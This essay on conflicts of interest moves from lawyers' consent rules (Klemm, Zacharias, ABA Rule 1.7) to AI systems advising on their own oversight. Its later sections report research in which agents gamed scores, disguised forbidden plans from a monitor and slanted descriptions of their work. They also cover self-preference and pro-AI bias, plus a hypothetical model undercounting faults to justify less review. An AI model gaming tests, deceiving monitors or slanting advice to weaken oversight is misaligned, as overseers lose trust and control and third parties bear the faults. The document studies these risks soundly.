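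Suppose the lawyer was right that the expected loss is $6,000. Nadia's consent is then informed, and if she cares only about money, it is also rational. A court that refused it for her own good would cost her $4,000.

The example has so far left out the customer, who will have to pay for the delay if Nadia and Paul fall out during the trial and their lawyer has to withdraw. If this risk adds an expected cost of $7,000 for him, then, leaving Paul aside, the arrangement saves $10,000 and costs $13,000, a net loss of $3,000. Nadia still gains $4,000, so more information would not change her mind. A court could reasonably refuse to give effect to her consent while accepting that she had made the right decision for herself.

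If the customer's cost were $1,000, the arrangement would save more than it cost, and refusing to give the consent effect would be harder to defend unless the customer had a right not to bear that risk at all.

A fixed ban might help clients whose lawyers give unreliable estimates, depending on how many clients are misled. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a large group of clients are all told their expected loss is $6,000. Those who heard the truth gain $4,000 each by consenting. The others face a loss of $15,000, so consenting leaves them each $5,000 worse off. If a court cannot tell which clients were misled, a ban makes the group better off only if more than four in nine were. Zacharias does not estimate how often lawyers mislead clients in this way, and the proportion probably differs between kinds of conflict.

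### California's old rule and the Klemms

Until 2018, the text of California's conflict rule let clients consent to any conflict between them. Mohr traces this to the state's first conduct rules, in 1928. In *Klemm v. Superior Court*, the court had to decide how far to follow the text.

Bailey wanted to represent both spouses in opposing the county's request that Dale pay $50 a month in child support. The county would have kept the money to recover the welfare benefits it was paying Gail. While she stayed on welfare, an order would have cost Dale, a carpenter with part-time work, $600 a year without giving her anything extra.

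The trial judge called the conflict actual because Gail might one day stop receiving welfare, and any support would then go to her. On appeal, Brown held that the conflict was only potential because husband and wife agreed on every point before the court. Clients could consent to a potential conflict, even at a hearing. If Gail later changed her mind and Dale resisted, Bailey could not represent either of them in a contested support hearing.

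Brown sent the case back for the trial judge to check that the consents were informed. He explained that a judge may normally take written consents at face value, but a judge who has doubts must investigate or tell the lawyer to do so. He also warned that a lawyer who fails to disclose a conflict properly can be liable for the client's losses.

Most of the reasons for overriding consent were weak in the Klemms' case. Bailey had no fee to protect. The court could award the children support regardless of their parents' agreement, and the county had its own lawyers to argue for the money. The serious doubt was whether Gail understood the arrangement, since she had given confused answers in court. Brown's order dealt with that doubt without banning the arrangement.

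Brown said that clients who oppose each other at a contested hearing could not give intelligent or informed consent to sharing a lawyer, and he called it "unthinkable" to let one lawyer argue for both. Zacharias noticed that these are separate arguments. The first is hard to accept, because a well-informed client may sensibly do without a separate lawyer who would cost more than the client could win. Brown's position therefore depends on the court's own need for lawyers who argue fully for their side. Zacharias doubted that courts always have this need. If opponents agree on the facts and the legal arguments are obvious, one lawyer might present both positions well enough for the judge to decide.

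Brown did not need to say any of this to decide the Klemms' appeal, so his remarks did not bind later courts. By 1998, according to Zacharias, judges had cited them with approval, but no court had used them to remove a lawyer when both clients had consented.

California's rule was also less absolute in practice than its text suggested. *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (Martinez, Cardona and colleagues, 2016) reprints the official notes to the old rule, which cite *Klemm* and warn that written consent "may not suffice for non-disciplinary purposes". A lawyer who had her clients' written consent was apparently safe from discipline under the rule, but a judge could still remove her from the case.

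California's Rules of Professional Conduct, in force since November 2018, include the ABA's three conditions. Mohr, who advised the commission that drafted the rules, explains that it wanted to write existing case law into them, not change it. Amy Bomse, a practising lawyer, told colleagues not to be alarmed, because most of the changes were already familiar from California cases.

The new rule seems to have made one practical difference. It omits the phrase about "non-disciplinary purposes", and a lawyer who acts despite a non-consentable conflict now breaks a conduct rule. Previously, she complied with the rule's text if her clients consented in writing, although she still risked removal by a judge or a claim from those clients.

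The Klemms could probably still share a lawyer in California. The official comments list an "uncontested" divorce among the matters in which one lawyer may represent both spouses with informed written consent. Bailey would have to reasonably believe that she could serve each of them competently. She could not represent both if Gail asked the court for support and Dale opposed it. Mohr justifies this ban as protecting the integrity of the court, which is the more convincing of Brown's two arguments.

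### Drawing the line in advance

In the 1990s Oregon tried to draw a clearer boundary. Clients could consent to a "likely" conflict but not to an actual one, in which the lawyer had to argue both sides of a point. Peter Jarvis and Bradley Tellam defended this approach in a 1997 article. They argued that when two clients oppose each other in business or in court, more for one necessarily means less for the other. They also thought that requiring separate lawyers in small cases would not cost much.

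The farmer with the missing chickens might disagree about the cost, since hiring a second lawyer could make a small claim not worth pursuing. Zacharias also found the boundary between potential and actual conflicts unclear. Potential conflicts range from hypothetical to nearly certain, and some actual conflicts are trivial. The judges in *Klemm* disagreed about whether the same facts showed a potential or an actual conflict. The Klemms might not have been able to share a lawyer in Oregon anyway, because its state bar had advised in 1991 that one lawyer should not usually represent both spouses in a divorce.

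In *Baldasarre v. Butler* (1993), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that one lawyer may not represent both buyer and seller in a complex commercial property deal, even with their informed consent. The ban covers this type of transaction whether or not the two sides have begun to disagree. Zacharias writes that the court did not explain its decision, and infers that the judges thought such deals too complicated for clients to understand the conflict.

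If that was the reason, it is a strange one, because people who make complex property deals are often experienced and can afford advice. A better reason would be that buyer and seller are opposed on so many terms. Leveque lists price, interest rate, payment terms, collateral and what each side must disclose. A lawyer who has to settle all of these for both sides can hardly avoid favouring one of them, even if both clients understand the danger.

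*Family Matters (1998)*, an article on conflicts in family law, rejects fixed lines of this kind. Families often come to a lawyer with a plan they have already agreed on, and they would probably ignore advice to hire separate lawyers. The article recommends that each lawyer assess whether she can serve every family member loyally. That would suit many families, but it leaves the decision to the lawyer, who gains most directly from the waiver.

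### Zacharias's proposal

Zacharias wanted separate rules for the separate reasons. He proposed three:

1. **A ban in litigation.** If a tribunal will decide the matter, or probably will, a lawyer may not act when her duties to someone else are likely to limit the evidence or arguments she can present. Consent makes no difference.
2. **A standard for consent.** In other conflicts between clients, both must consent after the lawyer has told them every foreseeable disadvantage of sharing her and every foreseeable advantage of having separate lawyers. She need not list the advantages of sharing, because Zacharias expected her to mention those anyway.
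3. **A duty on the lawyer.** Even with valid consent, she should refuse unless she reasonably believes that the clients understand the disadvantages, that they are choosing freely, and that the choice is reasonably consistent with their best interests.

States that wanted to stay closer to the ABA's approach could add further checks. In the strictest version, the lawyer would also have to believe that an independent lawyer would not serve the client better. Zacharias expected fewer disputes over disqualification under his rules, since courts would usually ask only whether the client was, or could be, properly informed. A lawyer who accepted work she should have refused could face discipline, a malpractice claim or the loss of her fee.

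The proposal separates the court's interests from the client's, which the ABA's 1983 rules did not do clearly. But its ban in litigation is too broad. Zacharias himself concluded that the ban would have stopped Bailey from representing the Klemms, even though they agreed about support and could not afford another lawyer. It would also seem to stop the man with the alibi from hiring the best lawyer in town, a choice Zacharias had called reasonable.

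In criminal cases the ban may be too narrow. It covers co-defendants whose defences at trial are partly inconsistent. If they agree about the defence and conflict only over whether one should make a deal with prosecutors, Zacharias leaves the decision to their lawyer, under the duty to consider their best interests. But the drug kingpin's lieutenant in Zacharias's example most needs independent advice in that situation.

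Zacharias assumed that, outside litigation, society has no interest in independent lawyers beyond the clients' own interests. That overlooks third parties affected by other legal work. Suppose a lawyer acts for both the buyer and the seller of a block of flats and, to keep the deal from falling through, does not ask about a faulty fire escape. The tenants bear the risk, even though both clients may be content.

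The duty also relies on the lawyer herself, whose incentives Zacharias distrusted. He admitted that few lawyers would be punished for breaking it, and cited a study of one jurisdiction in which only 13 of 2,031 client complaints in 1970 alleged a conflict of interest. He hoped that the rule would instead educate lawyers who were willing to follow it. That may work for a lawyer who has never thought about her motives, but it does little to protect clients from one who has already persuaded herself that they need her.

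Zacharias wrote his rules for lawyers with several clients. The litigation ban refers to duties owed to another person, so it would have covered Worth's duty to the police union, but not a lawyer who held back only to protect herself.

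## Where AI systems already advise on their own oversight, and whether the advice is slanted

Unlike a lawyer advising on her own accountability, an AI system advising on its own oversight may have no obvious reason to favor itself. Researchers therefore have to measure whether its advice is slanted, and the result may depend on what people ask it to do.

The hospital manager could give her letter-writing system four jobs. It could report facts about itself, such as how often its letters leave out a drug allergy. It could recommend a measure, such as whether doctors should read every letter or one in ten. It could write the tests or mark the results. Or it could decide which letters go to a doctor and which go straight to patients. Errors in the first job are the easiest to catch, because she can pull out fifty letters and count the omissions. In the last job, a bad letter may reach a patient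 before anyone looks at it.

### What AI companies have disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The report covers how much of the company's research AI systems perform and how well people can oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

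Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. They were therefore doing the first job, supplying facts about Claude that outsiders may use to decide how closely to watch the company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. It is hard to say whether bias would raise or lower the figure. A model that overrated Claude's contribution would make the research look more automated than it is, which would probably lead to more scrutiny.

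Some ratings of this kind are easy to check. In separate research on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read transcripts of working sessions and sort them by purpose, then compared the results with automatic logs. The logs recorded code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or changing code. But the 26 per cent depends on judging whether Claude or an engineer led the work, which can't be determined from a log.

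Automated systems also make decisions about Claude's agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Software therefore chooses which flagged transcripts people see, about one in 2,000, and if it consistently misses some kind of fault, nobody may find out.

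OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* says that one of OpenAI's advanced reasoning models reviews about 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of around half an hour.

Companies have a practical reason to hand this work to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, in a test by Anthropic, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

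That is a good reason to add the Claude reviewer to the human ones, but a weaker reason to replace them. All the bugs in the sample had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so the result shows that Claude catches some faults that people miss. It doesn't show how many of the faults people catch would get past Claude.

The Help Net Security article describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. They applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a description of a typical AI developer, which they compiled from public documents. When an agent submits code, it attaches an explanation of what it did and why. The researchers argue that reviewers tend to accept the explanation, which makes the review less independent. Over time, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agent's code and tests,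 so a fault the agent consistently overlooks can end up in the tests meant to catch it.

These predictions are based on how the companies say they work, not on measurements of real reviewers. The researchers also found no public record of who at these companies has the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside may well have that power, but outsiders cannot tell whose decision a model's report is meant to inform.

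### AI researchers that correct other models

No model in these arrangements recommends how closely people should supervise it. The nearest example is an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents worked out how to correct the faults of other AI models. The experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

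For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and wrote a short paper describing the method. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed. If *b* is the model's score on a test before training and *s* its score afterwards, with 1 as the maximum, then

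closed fraction = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by fixing the behaviour on only one test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers also hid one further test for each fault from them.

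The highest-scoring methods improved on the hidden test for all ten faults. They also did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

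The agents did no better when the researchers gave them a human idea to start from. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The scores came from tests that people had set up beforehand, not from the agents' opinion of themselves, and the suggestion does not extend to choosing what to test. Both points matter because the suggestion, taken alone, could sound like Claude's work being used to argue for less human involvement in that work.

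In the main experiment, the agents corrected small models, such as versions of Llama and Gemma, so they were not working on their own oversight. A smaller study came closer to that by having Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

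In this study, one Claude model, Sonnet 5, recommended how to correct another. Nothing in the result suggests that Sonnet 5 was lenient toward the other model, but the study was not designed to test for leniency. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so leaving some other fault uncorrected would not have changed the score.

### Agents that misdescribed their work

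In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 also acted as the monitor that approved each method, and it investigated agents suspected of cheating. It therefore approved, and later investigated, the work of other copies of itself.

Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4 per cent) involved cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a test and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. Some cases fell into more than one group. One agent planned to emphasize in its description that its material was "genuinely generic".

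This is the most direct evidence here of a slanted account. The agent shaped the description of its own work to get approval from the monitor that decided whether the work could go ahead. At most 18 of the 1,601 methods involved such an attempt, and none of those reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor also read the code, and a second monitor rejected any method whose paper did not match its code, so a persuasive description alone was not enough.

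The most likely explanation is the score, rather than any preference for weak supervision, because a method had to be approved before it could earn a score. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly reported that agents being tested seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test would score them.

The 2.4 per cent figure also comes from Opus 4.8 checking for cheating by Opus 4.8. If the model, as a reviewer, misses tricks that it uses as a researcher, the true figure is higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimised more strongly for its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

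### Preference for AI in general

An AI adviser might also be slanted because it thinks too highly of AI in general. An early, informal experiment found no sign of this in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The experimenter added publications about AI policy to CVs and asked the models to score the CVs, then made the titles friendlier to AI, for example by replacing "AI misuse" with "AI overregulation". The scores barely changed, and adding an explicit statement for or against AI at the top of the CV made no difference either.

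Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, used a different kind of question and found a strong pro-AI tendency in newer models. They tested four commercial models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) and 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each model 100 questions about the five best subjects to study, industries to work in, sectors for a start-up or places to invest, without mentioning AI.

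The commercial models included AI in 88 per cent of their lists and usually put it first, with an average position of 1.22. The open-weight models included it in 75 per cent, at an average position of 1.79. For start-ups, the commercial models listed AI every time.

AI may have been a good answer to some of these questions, so the researchers also asked one with a known answer. Fourteen models estimated the pay for 2,000 job titles taken from US visa records, half of them AI jobs and half other jobs in the same occupation, industry and area. For each title, the researchers calculated the percentage by which the estimate exceeded the real wage. A model that overestimated pay by 5 per cent for the other jobs and 15 per cent for AI jobs would have a bias towards AI of 10 percentage points. The commercial models averaged 10.29 points, ranging from 4.87 for Grok to 13.01 for Claude, and the open-weight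 models averaged 4.24.

A third experiment casts doubt on whether the models' preference for AI reflects a positive view of the field. The researchers looked inside 12 open-weight models to see which academic field each one represented as closest to phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". On average it was AI, but AI was also closest to "the most disappointing academic discipline". Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the models represent AI as a standard example of a field, so it comes up readily whatever the question.

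The CV experiment does not contradict these findings. It tested whether models reward people for liking AI, while Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether models themselves recommend AI. The two studies also used different models, so comparing their results cannot show whether the bias is new.

A model that thinks highly of AI's prospects may still advise close supervision, just as a person who thinks AI is the most important industry in the world might want it watched more closely than any other. The salary result is more worrying for the hospital manager, because it shows models making factual errors in AI's favor. If a system overestimated its own accuracy in the same way, she would check too few letters. But the study tested what models believe about pay, not about their own accuracy.

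### Preference for the model's own name

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate itself or its own output above comparable alternatives. It is closer to a lawyer's own-interest conflict than general enthusiasm for AI would be. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested for it with about 20,000 queries to four models.

In the first study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each had to put either their own name or a rival's after every word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war". All three favoured themselves on 87 to 98 per cent of the words, compared with about half for a model with no preference.

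The researchers had run this test on the public websites. When they repeated it on GPT-4o through the interface for software developers, the preference disappeared. They suspected that GPT-4o could no longer identify itself, because the public website gives it hidden instructions that begin with its name and the developers' interface does not. When asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered that it was Claude 2.0.

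They could therefore change the model's apparent identity with one added line of instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4o then favoured its real name, GPT, in the word test.

| What the instructions said | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o favoured whichever model it had been told it was, even when that meant ranking its real name last almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that when told it was ChatGPT it showed no clear preference between the two. The effect appeared even with Kingo, an invented model about which neither could have had any prior information.

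The preference extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98 per cent of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10 per cent when told it was the rival. Its preference between their chief executives changed less. Even when told it was ChatGPT, it favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman.

The models seem to have learned to associate "me" with "good", and the association attaches to whatever name the instructions supply. This differs from a lawyer's concern for her own reputation, which would not shift to a competitor's because somebody had changed the name on her door. Lehr and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the models are conscious or have a human sense of self.

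Word-association tests do not always predict how a model answers a practical question. The researchers mention that GPT-4o strongly associates men with some jobs in such tests but does not consistently choose men for them. They therefore also asked for advice on three decisions. The first was whether to hire a marketing manager who had praised one model and dismissed another. The second concerned security software built on one of the models. In the third, a hospital wanted to know how safe a medical chatbot was.

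The models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their supposed identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were much smaller than in the word tests, at about 0.05 to 0.55 points on the rating scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a GPT-based chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 and a Gemini-based one a rating of 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. The bias was reversed in one comparison, where Gemini, correctly told what it was, rated a Claude-based chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-based one.

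The chatbot test is the closest to the manager's situation, because a hospital that thinks a system is safer may check it less. But the questions didn't cover supervision, and a model could rate itself safe and still recommend regular checks. The researchers raise the possibility that later models might be biased towards their own continued operation, but they did not test for it. The four models are also older than those now reviewing code and running experiments at Anthropic.

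### Models grading their own output

A model that marks its own test results may not know that the work is its own. Lehr and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which models rated their own writing and judgements above those of other models. Some models write better than others, which may explain part of the difference, but a bias remained after researchers controlled for quality.

These studies don't establish the cause. A model may score its own text highly because the wording is familiar. It may also have learned that a certain style is good, so it writes in that style and rewards it. Other researchers found that models which are better at recognising their own text also favour it more, but that is a correlation. Hiding the author's name might remove the effect that Lehr and colleagues found, but it wouldn't remove a preference for a familiar style.

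A model can also judge itself poorly without favouring itself. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment on small models with hidden quirks, some about Italian food and some about submarines. The experimenters built oracles, which are tools that put a model's internal activity into words so that an auditor can look for something odd. They made one from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from a model with neither quirk. Another AI model then read the oracles' descriptions and tried to identify the quirk.

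In tests where the oracles worked from differences in internal activity, the Italian-food and submarine oracles usually missed their own quirks. On the Italian-food models, the neutral oracle had a detection accuracy of about 0.65 and the submarine oracle 0.57, but the Italian-food oracle had only 0.19. On the submarine models, the other two oracles reached about 0.7 and the submarine oracle 0.03.

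Perhaps an oracle with a quirk treats the quirk as normal and so has nothing odd to describe. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers expected much the same of an agent's code and tests. The experiment used small models with planted quirks, so it does not show how often this happens in large commercial ones. But it does show that poor self-assessment can occur without self-interest, because the submarine oracle had no reputation to protect and still failed almost completely on the one fault it shared with the model under test.

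### Testing advice about oversight directly

Neither Trabelsi's group nor Lehr's asked a model how closely people should supervise it. Researchers could test for slant directly by adapting the method Lehr's group used for identity. They could show a model the same record of errors in discharge letters several times and ask what percentage of the letters a doctor should check. Sometimes they would tell the model that it had written the letters, and sometimes that a rival model or a junior clerk had.

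Suppose the model recommended checking 20 letters when told that the clerk or the rival had written them, but only 10 when told that it had written them itself. The record of errors would be the same, so the difference could come only from the supposed author. If the model recommended 20 every time, it would show no self-preference, but experienced doctors might look at the same errors and recommend checking 40. The experiment would therefore also need the doctors' answer, to distinguish a preference for itself from a preference for light supervision in general.

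Developers train models to be polite and modest, so a model might instead recommend more checks on itself than on a clerk with the same record. That would also be a slant, though it would be less dangerous for patients and would mainly take more of the doctors' time.

The setting would matter as much as the question. GPT-4o showed no self-preference through the developers' interface but a very strong one on the public website, so a test of the bare model could miss a bias that appears once the hospital's supplier adds a name and instructions. A model might also answer more carefully if it recognised that it was being tested. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made a model more likely to recognise an evaluation for this reason. The most useful experiment would therefore put the question to the system the manager actually uses, with its usual instructions, during its ordinary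 work.

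## Applying the lawyers' test to an AI adviser

Priya runs engineering at a payroll software company. A coding model writes most of the code, and her engineers read every change before it goes live. The company would save $200,000 a year if the engineers read only one change in ten, so she asks the model whether that would be safe.

The model has the records of last year's reviews, in which the engineers caught 150 faults. It classes ten of them as serious, meaning they would have left somebody unpaid or exposed their bank details, and it recommends the cut. Independent engineers reading the same records would have classed 50 as serious, but nobody has asked them. If the company had reviewed one change in ten, picked at random, about nine in ten of the faults would have got through, including about nine serious ones by the model's count or 45 by the independent engineers' count.

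The numbers are only illustrations, but the slant in them is hard to see. Priya can check the figure of 150 by counting, but whether a fault was serious is a matter of judgement, so ten may look as reasonable to her as 50.

### Does the model have a conflict?

The American Bar Association's Rule 1.7 describes two forms of conflict, direct adversity and material limitation. Material limitation might apply here, if something other than Priya's interests is likely to affect the model's recommendation. Direct adversity does not apply, because the model is not working for anyone who opposes Priya.

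A sceptic would argue that a conflict of interest requires an interest, and software has none. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light is faulty but not disloyal, so its owner can recalibrate it and has no conflict to waive. Legal scholars used to take this for granted. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes one who wrote that people trust computers more than humans because computers "do not embezzle". Kolt saw only limited evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, though he thought that evidence was growing.

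The conflicting interest can belong to someone other than the adviser, as it does when a lawyer owes duties to a third person. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) presume that an AI assistant has no salary or pride to protect, so it could in principle be more loyal than any doctor or lawyer. But they also observe that companies build many assistants to benefit the company at the user's expense.

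Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "agentic loyalty problem". In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai write that this could happen because the company gave the agent hidden instructions, or because the agent's training gave it values that the user does not share, such as a preference for sellers who oppose animal cruelty.

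Priya's model could undercount serious faults for similar reasons. Its supplier may have instructed it to describe its own code as reliable, since customers buy more code if they trust it. Training may have rewarded answers that customers liked, and customers like to hear that they can save money. Or the model may fail to recognise certain faults as serious because it makes them itself.

An instruction from the supplier would create a conflict. A blind spot that benefits nobody is closer to the faulty scale, and calling it a conflict adds little. Both produce the same answer, ten serious faults, so Priya cannot tell from the answer which she is dealing with. Because Rule 1.7 is about the risk to the advice, she has good reason to treat the model as conflicted until somebody shows that it is not.

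Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, raise another possibility: that the model was never Priya's adviser. They describe OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models' behaviour as giving instructions from the platform and the developer priority over the user's. In one of its examples, a customer asks a shop assistant about a competitor's product, and the assistant steers the conversation back to the shop's own. Desai and Riedl conclude that an AI agent following such instructions would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it.

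In that case Priya has no conflict to waive. She is like a customer who has asked a salesman whether his product needs checking, and she should discount the answer. That is harder than discounting a salesman's answer, because the assistant works in the engineers' workspace and normally does what they ask.

### Who owes Priya a duty of loyalty?

Agency law governs people who act on another's behalf. It requires an agent to act for the benefit of the person she represents, called the principal. According to Kolt, this duty of loyalty forbids an agent from profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal or using the principal's confidential information for other purposes. The duty also fills gaps in instructions. When Priya asked whether she could cut the review, she did not think to ask the model to tell her if its supplier stood to gain from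 the answer. A duty of loyalty would require it to tell her anyway.

Kolt would like to extend the duty to AI agents, perhaps by requiring them to tell users about facts that could create a conflict. He also mentions a presumption of disloyalty, under which the agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. Priya's model would then have to justify its count of ten, which would help if she could check the explanation. Desai and Riedl warn that merely receiving an explanation may give users false comfort.

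Desai and Riedl also object to placing the duty on the software. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl fear that the more people treat software as an agent in its own right, the more often companies will try this defence. They want the companies to answer for their products, and they use agency law only to identify harms to prevent.

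Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, also put the duty on the people or company operating the system. They take no position on which systems should carry such a duty, but they explain how a designer would comply. The designer must work out what the system is for, identify its principals and assess their best interests before making the system loyal to those interests and careful in serving them. Priya's supplier might have trouble identifying the principals, since it would have to decide whether the model serves only her company or also the people whose wages pass through the software.

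The duty is best placed on the supplier, because it can be sued and it controls the training. It is less clear that anyone could tell whether the supplier had complied. Desai and Riedl are optimistic about commerce, where avoiding conflicts may be a clear enough goal that companies can design for it and prove they have met it. That is plausible for shopping, because the cheapest of several identical items is the right answer and a tester can look it up, but there is no similar way to check advice on how much code review is right.

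Kolt is more doubtful that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reply that software is easier to monitor than people are, and that ordinary safeguards, such as passwords and payment checks, limit what an agent can do. But a password does not limit what a model can recommend, and Priya is thinking of reducing monitoring.

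### Could anyone reasonably believe the advice will be sound?

Rule 1.7(b)(1) depends on whether the lawyer reasonably believes she can represent the client competently and diligently. An ethics committee comment published by the New Hampshire Judicial Branch adds that she must make this judgement independently and should use "extreme caution" before taking on the work. In Priya's case, it is not obvious whose belief should count.

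The model itself is a poor judge of whether its advice is objective. Kolt notes that researchers do not yet know how to establish what an AI agent knows, or whether it reports that knowledge accurately, so Priya learns very little if the model tells her its advice is objective. Chief Justice Minton distrusted defence lawyers as judges of their own conflicts because people rationalise. Similarly, a model that fails to recognise its own faults will probably fail to recognise problems with its advice too.

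The supplier knows how it trained the model and may have test results that Priya has never seen, but it also sells the model. Apart from the $200,000, Priya has no reason to fool herself about the model's quality, but she asked because she did not know the answer.

However, Priya can test the model's judgement on a sample of cases, which a lawyer's client usually can't do because a defendant cannot rerun his lawyer's advice on past trials. She can take 30 of the 150 faults at random and ask two engineers from outside the company to classify them without seeing the model's answers. If the model is right, they should find about two serious ones. If the true total is 50, they should find about ten. The test might take an afternoon, and people with no stake in the result could then say whether the model's judgement on this question is sound.

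This condition can therefore be met, but only after a test, and the test's result is limited. The sample contains only faults that Priya's engineers caught, so it shows nothing about the ones they missed. The supplier may also replace the model next month with a version that judges differently. And if Priya makes the cut, she will have less evidence for the next test, because her engineers would catch about 15 faults in the following year instead of 150. About five of those would be serious by the independent count, and about one by the model's. After three months she might have seen one serious fault or none, and either result would fit both counts.

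The American Bar Association had a similar worry about plea agreements, where routine waivers keep judges from seeing how defence lawyers perform. Priya's one other source of information would be complaints from people who had not been paid.

### Does any law forbid the role?

The AI equivalent of a prohibition under Rule 1.7(b)(2) would be a law restricting who may advise on oversight, rather than one setting how much oversight is required. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a rule of the second kind, which requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Such a rule can limit how far a company may cut its checks, whoever recommended the cut, while still letting the company take a model's advice on everything above the minimum.

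Laws about loyalty come closer to the condition, because they concern the adviser. According to Benthall and Shekman, the EU's Data Governance Act treats companies that manage the sharing of people's data as fiduciaries, who must act in those people's best interests. The Act also stops these companies from making their terms depend on how much a customer uses their other services, which removes one reason to give slanted service. A similar rule for coding models might stop a supplier from offering Priya a discount for reviewing less. But the Act covers companies that manage data sharing, and Benthall and Shekman say the law on fiduciary duties for computer systems in general is unsettled.

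### Is code review like a lawsuit?

The ban in Rule 1.7(b)(3) on claims between clients does not literally apply to Priya. The model is not her opponent's client, nobody has made a claim, and no tribunal will decide the matter. But the drafters based the ban on the need for somebody to develop each side's position fully, and that reason might also apply to oversight.

The argument for extending the test starts with the reviewer's job, which is to assume that the code is wrong and try to prove it. If the author decides how often the reviewer may try, the author has some control over the case against its own work, like a defendant who can choose how many prosecution witnesses the court hears. A review, like a trial, also protects third parties, so the author and the reviewer cannot agree between themselves to weaken it.

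On the other hand, Priya and the model's supplier both want code that works. Software engineers have long helped to plan the testing of their own work, and they often know best where its weak points are. On this view, code review is more like Ruth and Daniel's friendly reorganisation of the garden centre, and a ban would lose useful knowledge without preventing any real dispute.

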